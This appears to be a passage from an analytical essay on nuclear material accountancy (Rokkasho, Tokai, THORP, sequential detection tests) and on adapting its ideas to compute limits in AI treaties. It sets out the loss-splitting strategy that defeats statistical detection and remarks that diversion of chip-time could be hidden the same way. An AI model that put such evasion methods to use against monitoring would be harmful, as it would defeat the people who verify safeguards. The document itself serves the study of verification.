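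Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by measuring or estimating material while it moves through the process. The IAEA adopted it at Tokai in 1991, and for Rokkasho it designed checks of the in-process inventory about every ten days. When the periods between checks are this short, measurement errors in the inventory matter more than those in the flow. Some of that inventory sits in columns and evaporators where nobody can measure it directly, so the operator built scale models of this equipment to learn how to estimate the contents. Kuperman and colleagues report a total uncertainty of 6% for one of the instruments that measure plutonium inside Rokkasho. With 130 kg present, that uncertainty would be about one SQ. A thief could also spread the loss over many short balance periods.

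American laboratories developed better neutron counters for waste. These infer the amount of plutonium from the neutrons it emits. They work well on clean, well-characterised material but much less well on the contaminated mixtures that make up most waste.

Miller's figure is still a forecast 36 years later, because Rokkasho's system has not yet been tested in commercial operation. Construction began in 1993, with completion planned for 1997, and the operator ran tests with radioactive material between 2006 and 2008 (Suzuki, *Rokkasho redux*, 2023). By May 2026 the operator had moved the completion date back 27 times (Jiji Press, *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant*, 2026). The government was holding to the deadline of March 2027, while the governor of the prefecture said that the plant would "definitely be delayed" again. Even under that deadline, reprocessing would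 start only in the second half of the 2027 fiscal year (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Rokkasho costs rise again*, 2025). The plant was still incomplete in September 2026 (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026).

### Tokai, Cadarache and THORP

Older plants have already had this problem. A factory at Tokai that makes reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides opened in 1988, and plutonium powder soon began to stick inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where the plant handles it. The operator, PNC, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on an instrument to measure this hold-up in place, but its measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, partly because of biases. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the measurement would be uncertain by more than 10 kg,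 so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of an SQ with 95% confidence.

According to the NPEC paper, the IAEA then wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and remove the powder, but PNC resisted. The dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant and spent $100 million on replacing gloveboxes and recovering plutonium. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Kuperman and colleagues point out that the MUF might still have exceeded one SQ.

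Tokai also had between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium in scrap, according to press reports from the mid-1990s. Instruments could measure the most contaminated scrap only to within 10 to 50%, against an international standard of 4%. Even at 10%, the uncertainty on 150 kg is 15 kg. By the 3.29σ rule, a theft would have to reach about 49 kg, or six SQs, to have a 95% chance of being detected. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform so that laboratories could analyse it properly.

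The discrepancy at Tokai's reprocessing plant was larger and took longer to be disclosed. The plant started up in 1977, and in January 2003 Japan disclosed a cumulative gap of 206 kg, about 25 SQs, between the plutonium estimated to be in the spent fuel it received and the plutonium it had measured. This gap is called a shipper/receiver difference. It is not the same as MUF, because the shipper's figure comes from calculations of how much plutonium each reactor had produced. Ehinger and Johnson note that studies of Tokai's records found a different bias for each type of reactor, which is another example of systematic error.

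A few months later Japan revised the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It said that 106 kg of the rest had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal tubes that held the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium. Such decay is expected, but the NPEC paper questions how Japan could know any of these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and discarded tubes is hard to measure. The original 206 kg was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed, and the remaining 59 kg was a little under 1%. A discrepancy of that size is about what measurement error would produce under the IAEA's own standard, but it is also more than seven SQs.

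Estimates of hold-up can be badly wrong even at the end of a plant's life. When the French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, according to Kuperman and colleagues, the French Atomic Energy Commission had collected 22 kg during the clean-out and thought the total might reach 39 kg.

At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, the loss was real, although the plutonium never left the site. A pipe feeding one of the two tanks used for accounting broke, and 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 19 tonnes of uranium leaked out. Published figures for the plutonium differ. Both the NPEC paper and Kuperman and colleagues give 190 kg, or almost 24 SQs, but the second account builds on the first, so it is not independent confirmation. The figure is plausible because it is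 1% of the uranium, roughly the usual proportion in spent fuel.

The leak began around the middle of 2004. Several of the safety instruments were malfunctioning, and nobody noticed anything until March 2005, about eight months later, when the accountants spotted an abnormal shipper/receiver difference. By then, many SQs had leaked. It took another month to establish that there was a leak, and the public learned of it on 9 May.

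The critics complain that, for months or years, the accounts in these cases could not have ruled out the theft of plutonium. The critics do not claim that anyone stole any.

### Seals, cameras and process monitoring

Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved at Rokkasho had always recognised that the measurements could not statistically detect the diversion of one SQ. The IAEA therefore supplements the balance with a programme to check that the plant operates as declared. The programme uses more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, about 70 surveillance cameras and an on-site laboratory. Cameras and radiation detectors follow the spent fuel from the storage pond to the machine that cuts it up. Sensors track the solution in the tanks, and inspectors can take random samples and visit parts of the plant at short notice.

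These measures rely on a different kind of evidence. To remove solution from a monitored tank, a thief would have to explain or hide the fall in its level and make the readings from neighbouring tanks consistent with it. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The operator could have falsified those charts, but Ehinger and Johnson think that falsifying so many consistently would have taken a great effort. This kind of check also depends less on the plant's size, because eight kilograms may be a tiny part of a year's throughput and still cause a visible drop in one tank.

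*Data*, an account of Japan's plutonium stock by the citizens' group CNIC, reports that the Japanese government has made the same defence. CNIC replied that material balances remain the core of IAEA safeguards. Kuperman and colleagues make the more practical objection that a reprocessing plant has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that cameras and seals cannot cover large parts of it. They regard surveillance as a useful addition to better accounting, but not a substitute for it.

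THORP is their best evidence. Its operator and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, declared in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there. Euratom also had access to process data and ran its own statistical tests. Yet a leak continued for eight months without either of them raising an alarm. Afterward, the operator said that its accounting system had never been designed to track material so closely, and recommended a new system for that purpose. The leak shows that having the data does not guarantee that anyone will notice a loss, though it does not prove that Rokkasho's newer and denser network would fail too.

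Another weakness is that the equipment is not fully independent. The NPEC paper objects that the IAEA has to share the Rokkasho laboratory with the plant's operator. Ehinger and Johnson, who know the arrangement first-hand, describe the laboratory as shared with the Japanese state inspectorate, which is hardly more reassuring if the state is the suspected diverter. Inspectors also draw their samples through the operator's sampling system, although the IAEA added equipment to confirm that each sample comes from the right tank and that nobody has tampered with it. Most of the monitoring systems originally had few or no ways to authenticate their data, and adding these later was expensive. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent systems wherever possible.

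The benefit of the extra layers is therefore hard to judge. Ehinger and Johnson describe the assurance they add but give no detection probability for the combined system, so we can't compare it with the 6% for the annual balance. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards said the most important factor in its success was open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. The NPEC paper concludes that even the most sophisticated system would probably fail without that cooperation, and a state that meant to divert plutonium would have a strong reason not to cooperate.

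## Detecting one large diversion and many small ones

A plant that balances its books every week instead of once a year gives inspectors a series of figures instead of one, which should reveal a sudden loss sooner and a slow loss as a pattern. In the late 1970s and 1980s, statisticians developed tests for such series that work well against many kinds of loss. They also proved that if a thief spreads the loss in the right way, the extra balances don't improve the chance of detection.

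### The IAEA's definitions

In the IAEA glossary, an abrupt diversion takes one SQ in a single action, and a protracted diversion adds up to one SQ within a single material balance period. Taken literally, neither definition covers a state that takes 4 kg of plutonium a year for two years. The state ends up with one SQ, but it never takes a whole one in a single action or annual balance period. Inspectors can look for such a loss in the cumulative MUF, the sum of the MUF over several balance periods.

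Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982), in *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, describe abrupt diversion as lasting perhaps a week and protracted diversion perhaps a year, and note that safeguards must deal with all the patterns in between. For instance, a thief might take 2 kg in each of four separate weeks.

### How successive balances are linked

Frequent material balances depend on near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator sends the IAEA data on the plant's inventory and transfers, with their uncertainties, almost as soon as the data are produced.

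Neighbouring balances are negatively correlated because one week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory. Suppose that on Friday evening the operator overestimates the plutonium in the tanks by 3 kg. This week's closing inventory is then 3 kg too high, which makes this week's MUF 3 kg too low and next week's MUF 3 kg too high. This error disappears when inspectors add the two balances together.

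Systematic errors have the opposite effect. They push every week's MUF in the same direction, so adding the weeks together makes the error larger.

*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) works out both effects for a model reprocessing plant. The plant handles 1,000 tonnes of heavy metal, including 10 tonnes of plutonium, in a year of 200 working days. It closes a balance every five working days. About 250 kg of plutonium passes through in that time, and another 450 kg is inside the process. The operator measures each input batch with random and systematic errors of 1% each, and each product batch with errors of 0.2%.

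To combine the errors, one adds their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations:

| Source of error | Variance in one week (kg²) | Variance over 60 weeks (kg²) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing inventories | 8.95 | 8.95 |
| Random errors in transfers | 0.46 | 27 |
| Systematic errors in transfers | 6.61 | 23,796 |
| Total | 16.0 | 23,833 |
| Standard deviation of the MUF (σ) | 4.0 kg | 154.4 kg |

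Over 60 weeks, the inventories in the middle cancel, leaving only the first and last. The variance from random errors grows 60-fold, while the variance from systematic errors grows 3,600-fold (60²). Nearly all of the final uncertainty is therefore systematic.

From the same figures, the correlation between two weeks that are not neighbours is 6.61/16.0, or 0.41, because they share only the systematic errors. Neighbouring weeks also share an inventory with a variance of 4.48, which lowers their correlation to 0.13.

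The calculation assumes that nobody recalibrates the instruments during the 60 weeks. If the operator recalibrated them every week and the remaining bias were different each time, the overall σ would be only 20.8 kg.

### The cumulative MUF test

Under the 3.29σ rule, a loss in a single week must reach about 13.2 kg to have a 95% chance of raising an alarm. The Karlsruhe study gives 1.8 kg as the loss with a 50% chance, but this appears to be a slip, since its own formula gives 1.645 × 4.0, or 6.6 kg. Inspectors might detect smaller losses by adding the weekly results together.

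In the cumulative MUF test, inspectors calculate a running total at the end of each week:

CUMUF after k weeks = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFₖ.

Each week, they compare the total with that week's threshold, which generally rises over time because the total becomes more uncertain. If the total exceeds the threshold, they raise an alarm at once. If it stays below every threshold through the last week, they conclude that nothing is missing.

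These thresholds have to be higher than for a single test, because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. With 60 independent tests and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each test could have a rate of only 0.085%, which raises its threshold from 1.645σ to about 3.14σ. In the model plant, the chance of detecting one SQ taken in a single week would then fall from 64% to about 13%. Successive running totals share most of their data, so they need a smaller correction than independent tests. Simulation is a convenient way to find that correction.

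Argentesi and colleagues wanted a test that would also find losses that begin or end in the middle of the series. They tested every run of consecutive balances, from single weeks up to the whole series, which makes 325 tests for 25 balances. They then used simulations to choose an alarm threshold that kept the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

In the simulations, a loss of about three standard deviations in one balance raised an alarm 53% of the time. The normal formula gives a chance of about 91% if inspectors know in advance which balance to test, and about 7% if they test only the sum of all 25. Not knowing when the theft took place therefore makes detection less likely, but searching all the runs still catches many losses that the overall balance would miss. The method also estimates when the loss began and ended.

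### Page's test

Another way to deal with an unknown starting date comes from quality control in factories. E. S. Page published it in 1954, and engineers know it as the CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum". Inspectors start with a score of zero and update it every week:

new score = old score + MUF − k, or zero if the result is negative.

Each week they subtract a constant allowance, k, so that small positive values do not build up. They raise an alarm when the score exceeds a limit, h.

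If k = 1 kg, h = 6 kg and five weekly MUFs are 2, −3, 3, 4 and 3 kg, the score goes 1, 0, 2, 5, 7, and the alarm comes in the fifth week. Page's test resets the score to zero in the second week, when it would otherwise go negative, so apparent gains can't build up and hide later losses. In a plain running total they can. If measurement errors produce an apparent gain of 20 kg early in the year, a later theft of 20 kg only brings the total back to zero.

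A test repeated indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm, so users usually judge it by its average run length, the average number of weeks until an alarm. This should be long when nothing is missing and short when something is. For a simple test of independent weekly balances with a 5% false alarm rate, the average wait for a false alarm is 1/0.05, or 20 weeks.

### Correcting for correlation

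Inspectors can make either kind of test more sensitive by first removing the correlation between the balances. Each week they use the earlier MUFs to predict the new one, then test only the difference between the prediction and the actual figure. For the second week in the model plant, the calculation is

corrected MUF₂ = MUF₂ − 0.13 × MUF₁.

Later predictions use data from all the preceding weeks. If the MUF has averaged 2 kg a week for months because the input tank reads high, the prediction for next week will be close to 2 kg. A MUF of 10 kg will then stand out, but one of 2 kg will not.

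K. B. Stewart introduced a version of this correction in 1958 to improve the estimate of each period's opening inventory. It suits losses that start or stop during the series. But the correction will also hide a steady theft that was under way from the first week, because the earlier balances look the same whether the tank reads 2 kg too high or someone is taking 2 kg.

### The split that is hardest to detect

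A thief who knows about these tests will try to spread the loss so that none of them works well. In 1981, Avenhaus and Jaech found the best strategy for each side when the thief wants a fixed total, M, and can divide it among the balance periods in any way. As Avenhaus and colleagues explain, the inspectors should test only the overall balance and ignore all the inventories in between. With a false alarm rate of 5%, their chance of detecting the loss is

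Φ(M/σ_total − 1.645),

where σ_total is the standard deviation of the overall balance and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The overall balance depends on the total amount missing and not on when it was taken, so inspectors who use it are guaranteed this detection probability however the thief spreads the loss.

The thief can also stop them from doing any better. Suppose nobody has stolen anything but the measurement errors add up to M. The correlations between the balances determine how that error would, on average, be spread over the weeks. If the thief takes exactly those amounts, the weekly figures look just as they would after a measurement error of the same total, and only the total gives any evidence of theft. Statisticians prove this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test when the pattern of loss is known. For this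 pattern, that test is the overall balance.

The amount to take in a given week is

M × (covariance of that week's MUF with the total MUF) / σ_total².

In the Karlsruhe model, this means an almost even loss. To steal 50 kg over 60 weeks, the thief takes 0.84 kg in the first and last weeks and 0.83 kg in each of the others. For this loss, M/σ_total is 50/154.4, or 0.324. Subtracting 1.645 gives −1.321, so the chance of an alarm is Φ(−1.321), or 9.3%. With nothing missing, the chance would be 5%, so stealing six bombs' worth of plutonium raises it by about four percentage points.

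The chance of detecting a loss of 500 kg is 94.5%. It reaches 95% if the thief takes 508 kg, or about 8.5 kg a week, which is slightly more than one SQ every working week for a year and a half.

Waiting longer doesn't help much either. The amount stolen grows in proportion to the number of weeks, but so does the uncertainty, because the systematic errors persist, and the ratio between them soon levels off. For the same reason, steady diversion of chip-time would be hard to find in usage records with a constant bias.

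Better calibration could improve the chance of detecting this thief far more than any choice of test could. With the σ_total of 20.8 kg that Avenhaus and colleagues calculate for weekly recalibration, the same formula gives a 78% chance of detecting the 50 kg. This is a best case, since successive calibrations may share an error, for example if the laboratory uses the same faulty standard each time.

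### Detecting surely and detecting soon

To use the overall balance, inspectors have to wait until the end of the series. In the model plant this takes a year and a half, while a well-prepared state needs only one to three weeks to turn a pure plutonium compound into metal components. Avenhaus and colleagues describe a conflict in which inspectors should test as late as possible to maximise the probability of detection, but should also take and test intermediate inventories to shorten the time to detection. They knew of no test that minimises detection time as the Neyman–Pearson test maximises detection probability. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* likewise concludes that no test can be both the most sensitive and the most timely, and that tests can be compared only by trying them on selected patterns of loss.

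The cumulative material unaccounted for (MUF) test is a reasonable compromise because it allows an early alarm and still offers a guarantee. It is weakest against a thief who waits and takes everything in the last week, when inspectors have already used up part of their false alarm allowance. In the model plant, its detection probability against an almost even loss is always within ten percentage points of the overall balance's.

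A two-week series shows the trade-off. Suppose the thief takes 19.9 kg in total, which the overall balance would detect with 95% probability. The cumulative MUF test detects it with 93.6% probability if the thief splits the theft evenly between the weeks, and 92.6% if all of it happens in the second week. A test of the two corrected balances detects the even split with only 88% probability, but the second-week theft with 99.9%.

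In *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) studied how inspectors should act if early detection has value in itself, using a game with two balance periods between an inspector and a plant operator who may divert material. When timing does not matter, the solution is again to test the sum of the two balances at the end. When the inspector suffers a penalty for material that disappears in the first period and goes unnoticed until the second, it is worth raising some alarms after the first period as well.

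The operator responds by taking less at the beginning. In one set of Avenhaus and Zamir's solutions, raising the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.6 cuts the operator's first-period share from 50% to 32% and lowers the inspector's alarm threshold for that period by nearly half. The overall detection probability barely changes, from 39% to 40%, but the false alarm rate rises from 8% to almost 11%. These numbers depend on payoffs they chose for illustration, so only the direction of the changes means much for a real plant. The inspector gets earlier alarms partly by accepting more false ones, and the operator can avoid some of the earlier alarms by waiting.

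### Results for the model plant

Avenhaus and colleagues compared six tests over the 60 weeks, each with an overall false alarm rate of 5%, including an ideal test that is given the pattern of loss in advance. The table shows how four of the practical tests performed when the thief took 50 kg in different ways.

| When the 50 kg disappears | Cumulative MUF test | Page's test on the MUF | Separate tests of corrected balances | Page's test on corrected balances |
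|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost evenly, weeks 1–60 | 8.5% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Evenly, weeks 1–40 | 11.7% | 9.4% | 39.0% | 99.8% |
| Evenly, weeks 11–50 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 24.5% | 95.7% |
| Weeks 10–15 and 35–40 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Every fifth week, weeks 1–36 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 55.4% | 99.9% |

When the thief takes the plutonium in two six-week blocks, the loss is about 4.2 kg a week, or one SQ every two weeks. Both tests of the corrected balances detect it almost every time, about two to five weeks after the thefts begin, according to the study's table of average run lengths. (The accompanying text gives 10 to 14 weeks, which does not fit the table.) Page's test on the corrected balances also works well for smaller losses. If the thief takes a total of 30 kg in two such blocks, it raises an alarm 91 to 98% of the time, depending on when the blocks fall.

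The same tests have only a 5% chance of detecting the almost even loss. That is no better than the false alarm rate, so inspectors would get as many alarms if nobody had stolen anything. Even when the almost even loss is 500 kg, Page's test on the corrected balances detects it only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for Page's test on the original MUF.

The first two rows of the table show that a thief who takes 0.83 kg a week until the end has a 5.3% chance of being detected, while one who takes not much more, 1.25 kg a week, and stops after 40 weeks has a 99.8% chance. The study's graphs show that inspectors are unlikely to notice the 40-week theft while it is going on. The alarm comes after the theft stops, on average around week 50. By then the correction treats the weekly loss as normal, so its absence looks like a gain. Detection is very reliable but not timely, because the thief already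 has all 50 kg.

A careful thief would therefore start as early as possible and never stop. That is hard for someone who bribes a technician, but easier for a state that runs the plant and can build the diversion into its operation from the first day.

The sixth test, known as a power-one test, also uses the corrected balances. Its thresholds rise so that the total false alarm rate can stay below a set limit even if the series never ends, while a constant loss should eventually raise an alarm with certainty. That alarm can take a long time, and within 60 weeks the test detected only 5% of almost even losses of 50 kg and about half of those of 500 kg.

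Since no test is best for every pattern, Avenhaus and colleagues recommend using two, one based on the cumulative sum and one on the corrected balances. They advise against running all the tests at once because there would be too many false alarms. Even two tests have to split the allowed false alarm rate. If each gets 2.5%, the threshold for the overall balance rises from 1.645σ to 1.96σ. That test's chance of detecting an almost even loss of 500 kg drops from 94.5% to 90%, and for 50 kg it drops from 9% to 5%. This reduction seems acceptable because the second test catches most of the other patterns.

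There are two reasons to expect worse results in a real plant. Inspectors need to know exactly how large the errors are and how they are correlated to correct the balances, and the study does not show what happens if they get this wrong. It also assumes that the operator has not falsified the data.

### What process monitoring adds

Process monitoring of the kind used at Rokkasho lets inspectors compare, many times a day, what leaves one tank with what reaches the next. This should make a sudden theft easier to detect and locate.

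It is less clear how much it helps against a loss spread evenly over time. In the Karlsruhe model, a thief who takes 50 kg over 300 working days removes about 167 grams a day, or a third of one percent of the plutonium that passes through. The instruments on two neighbouring tanks may well disagree by that much without any theft. Inspectors can learn the usual disagreement and watch for changes, but if a theft has gone on since the plant opened, the disagreement they treat as usual will already include it.

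More monitoring systems also mean more false alarms. If 50 independent systems each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, each system's rate would have to be about 0.1%, which would require higher alarm thresholds.

Monitoring can, however, catch the act of removal as well as the missing material. A thief taking 167 grams a day has to draw off solution 300 times, and a camera or valve sensor may record any of those removals, however small. If each removal had just a 1% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Dividing the theft into smaller pieces hides it from the material balance but gives cameras and sensors more chances to detect it. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a thief could use the same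 unmonitored pipe on all 300 days.

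## How much compute should count as significant

If we adapt the nuclear definition to AI, a significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of training compute that we can't rule out could be enough to make a prohibited model. Proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference, whereas the best-known critics of the plutonium SQ asked for an eightfold cut. The range is so wide partly because the proposals are meant to prevent different things, and partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability takes.

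### From a capability to a number

The drafters of an agreement first have to choose the capability they want to prevent. Scher and colleagues want to prevent AI systems that could automate AI research, since such systems could find more efficient algorithms to make up for a shortage of chips. Other drafters might want to prevent systems that give substantial help with biological weapons, or any system more capable than the best existing models.

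They then have to estimate the least compute that reaches this capability with the best known methods. The amount the first developer used is probably too high, because later developers can copy a method that already works. If no model has the capability yet, there is nothing to measure. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They therefore start from existing models that seem harmless. This gives an amount of compute that looks safe but doesn't show where the danger begins, which could be just above their limit or a thousand times higher.

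The estimate also needs a margin, which works in the opposite direction from the nuclear one. The IAEA's SQ is larger than the amount of plutonium in a finished bomb because it allows for scrap. AI developers also waste compute, on failed runs and experiments, but a cheat with a working recipe can avoid most of that. The drafters should worry more that someone has better methods than the published ones, or will have them before the next revision of the limit. Both possibilities call for a lower figure:

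limit = C ÷ (m × g^t).

Here C is the least compute known to reach the capability, m is a safety factor for unknown methods, g is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, and t is the number of years until the next revision.

Suppose that an agreement aims to prevent anything more capable than Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that nobody yet knows how to match it with less compute. If the compute required falls threefold each year, the limit is revised every two years and the safety factor is 10, then the limit is 5 × 10^26 ÷ (10 × 9), or about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 440 chip-years. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, the limit is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 110 chip-years. The safety factor is a guess, and it affects the limit as much as anything else in the formula.

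### Conversion time for compute

The IAEA pairs each SQ with a conversion time, which assumes that the state has already built and tested everything it needs. The equivalent assumption for AI is that the cheat has the data, the code and the staff ready. The conversion time is then roughly the time it takes to train the model:

time in years = chip-years ÷ number of H100s.

A limit of 80 chip-years takes a year to reach with 80 H100s, but only about seven hours with 100,000. The conversion time for plutonium metal is 7 to 10 days, and a state can't shorten it much by owning more plutonium. With compute, the time depends almost entirely on how many chips the cheat can use at once, so a timeliness goal has to account for cluster size. An inspector who visited a cluster of 80 chips every few months would have a good chance of catching the run before it finished, but a run on 100,000 chips could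 start and finish between daily visits.

Late detection is also less useful than in the nuclear case. Inspectors who learn of a diversion after a month may still find the plutonium, and the amount will not have grown, but the owner of a finished model can copy it to any number of places. For similar reasons, Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system. Afterwards, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require much more invasive measures.

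### The limits in treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which name a limit on training compute. One is by Scher and colleagues, and the others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The last column of the table shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each limit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre of about that size is the smallest that satellite images reliably reveal, if nobody is trying to hide it.

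| Proposal | Rule | Training compute | Chip-years | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 0.8 | 42 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | 8 | 7 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on training | 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban on training | 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 29 days |
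| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Licence | 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Ban on training | 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 8 years |

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below what developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expected models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They also cite precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

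The lower figure of 10^22 FLOP is meant to be high enough that hobbyists don't cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would reach it in about a week, which fits their assumption of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. With the chip-year used here, they would take 18 days. Models trained with this much compute have so far seemed harmless. By monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would also learn how much developers can now achieve with a given amount of compute, and could adjust the limits accordingly.

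The limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which is any further training of a model after the main run, and it applies to models that already existed when the agreement took effect. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can forbid people to improve them much. *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, however little compute it takes, so somebody has to judge whether a modification does that.

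*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the same three numbers and calls them best guesses. The draft appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book that argues for a ban on superintelligence. The treaty would count operations either as they are or converted to their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer could not halve its reported total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

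A ban at 10^24 FLOP would be 500 times below Grok 4's estimated training compute, one at 10^25 would be 50 times below it, and one at 10^27 would be twice as high. A ban at 10^27 would therefore have permitted every training run with a public estimate as of mid-2026. It can't be an SQ for anything those models can already do, although it might work as a ceiling on future growth, with the licence requirement at 10^25 FLOP providing most of the day-to-day control. The 10^24 limit is the only one of the three that leaves a wide margin below the frontier, but it is also the hardest to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s, more than enough to reach it within a year, fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling.

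They call the point at which a limit becomes too low for a policy to work its "enforcement breaking point". The IAEA would have had a similar problem with a lower SQ for plutonium. It would be more honest for a drafter to base the figure on the danger than to choose a limit that inspectors can enforce and call it significant. The drafter could then publish separately how likely inspectors are to detect a violation.

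### Breakout time

Another approach starts from breakout time, which in nuclear diplomacy means the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying with its obligations. The 2015 agreement with Iran restricted the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that breakout would take at least a year. The drafters of an AI agreement could likewise estimate how long governments need to notice a violation and respond, then restrict models and chips tightly enough that even a skilled and well-funded team would need at least that long to build a dangerous system.

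This approach addresses a weakness of fixed limits, which is that a limit just below the dangerous level does little good if someone can reach that level within a month. Current models also help researchers build the next ones, so permitting a more capable model both reduces the work remaining and speeds it up. Drafters who use breakout time can trade one restriction for another, for instance by allowing stronger models but fewer chips.

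The computing part of breakout time is currently very short. The largest known data centre of mid-2026 could perform 10^24 FLOP in an hour and 10^27 FLOP in six weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly broke their proposed agreement might build superintelligence too quickly for others to stop it. Building it might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and to rely on verification and the threat of enforcement instead.

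The larger difficulty is that most of the breakout time might be research, and nobody knows how to estimate how long that will take. Breakout time for uranium can be calculated from the stock, its enrichment, and the number and performance of the centrifuges, but for AI it depends on how soon somebody has the right idea. The drafters might have to aim for a breakout time of two or three years to be reasonably confident of getting at least one. They would also still need a significant quantity, because they can't work out how long a team needs to reach a dangerous amount of compute without specifying that amount. Breakout time is therefore more useful for deciding how strict the limits should be than for replacing them.

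### A figure that falls every year

The plutonium figure stays fairly steady for physical reasons. Weapon designers learned to use less plutonium, but no design works below some minimum amount, and 8 kg is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was in 1977. Training compute has no known minimum of this kind, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure this algorithmic progress. The first is the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, which a drafter can use to decide how fast to lower the limit. The second is the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute, which shows what people will be able to do legally if the limit stays where it is.

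Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute for a given capability falls threefold each year. More recent work gives a wider range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. In October, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that the existing estimates still differ by an order of magnitude. The consequences for a limit of 10^24 FLOP are:

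| Fall in compute per year | Time for the limit to fall tenfold | Limit after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP (3 chip-years) |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP (0.4 chip-years) |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP (3 hours on one H100) |

The highest rate may well not last three years, but even one year of it would reduce the limit from 80 chip-years to just over one. At the lowest rate, threefold a year, algorithmic progress has already used up the margin that Scher and colleagues left for it. That rate multiplies what a developer can do with a given amount of compute by 4.3 over the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026. A run of 10^24 FLOP today could therefore achieve as much as a run of about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

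Meanwhile, legitimate developers want to train larger models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The drafters would have to ask for a lower limit each year while the industry asked for a higher one.

An average rate can also mislead, because progress comes in jumps. Most current language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Ho and colleagues credit it with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to nearly two years of average progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the saving depends heavily on the size of the training run. Its figures imply that switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 350 at the scale of the largest runs in 2023. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic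 progress could amount to a factor of only 20, or 1.35 a year.

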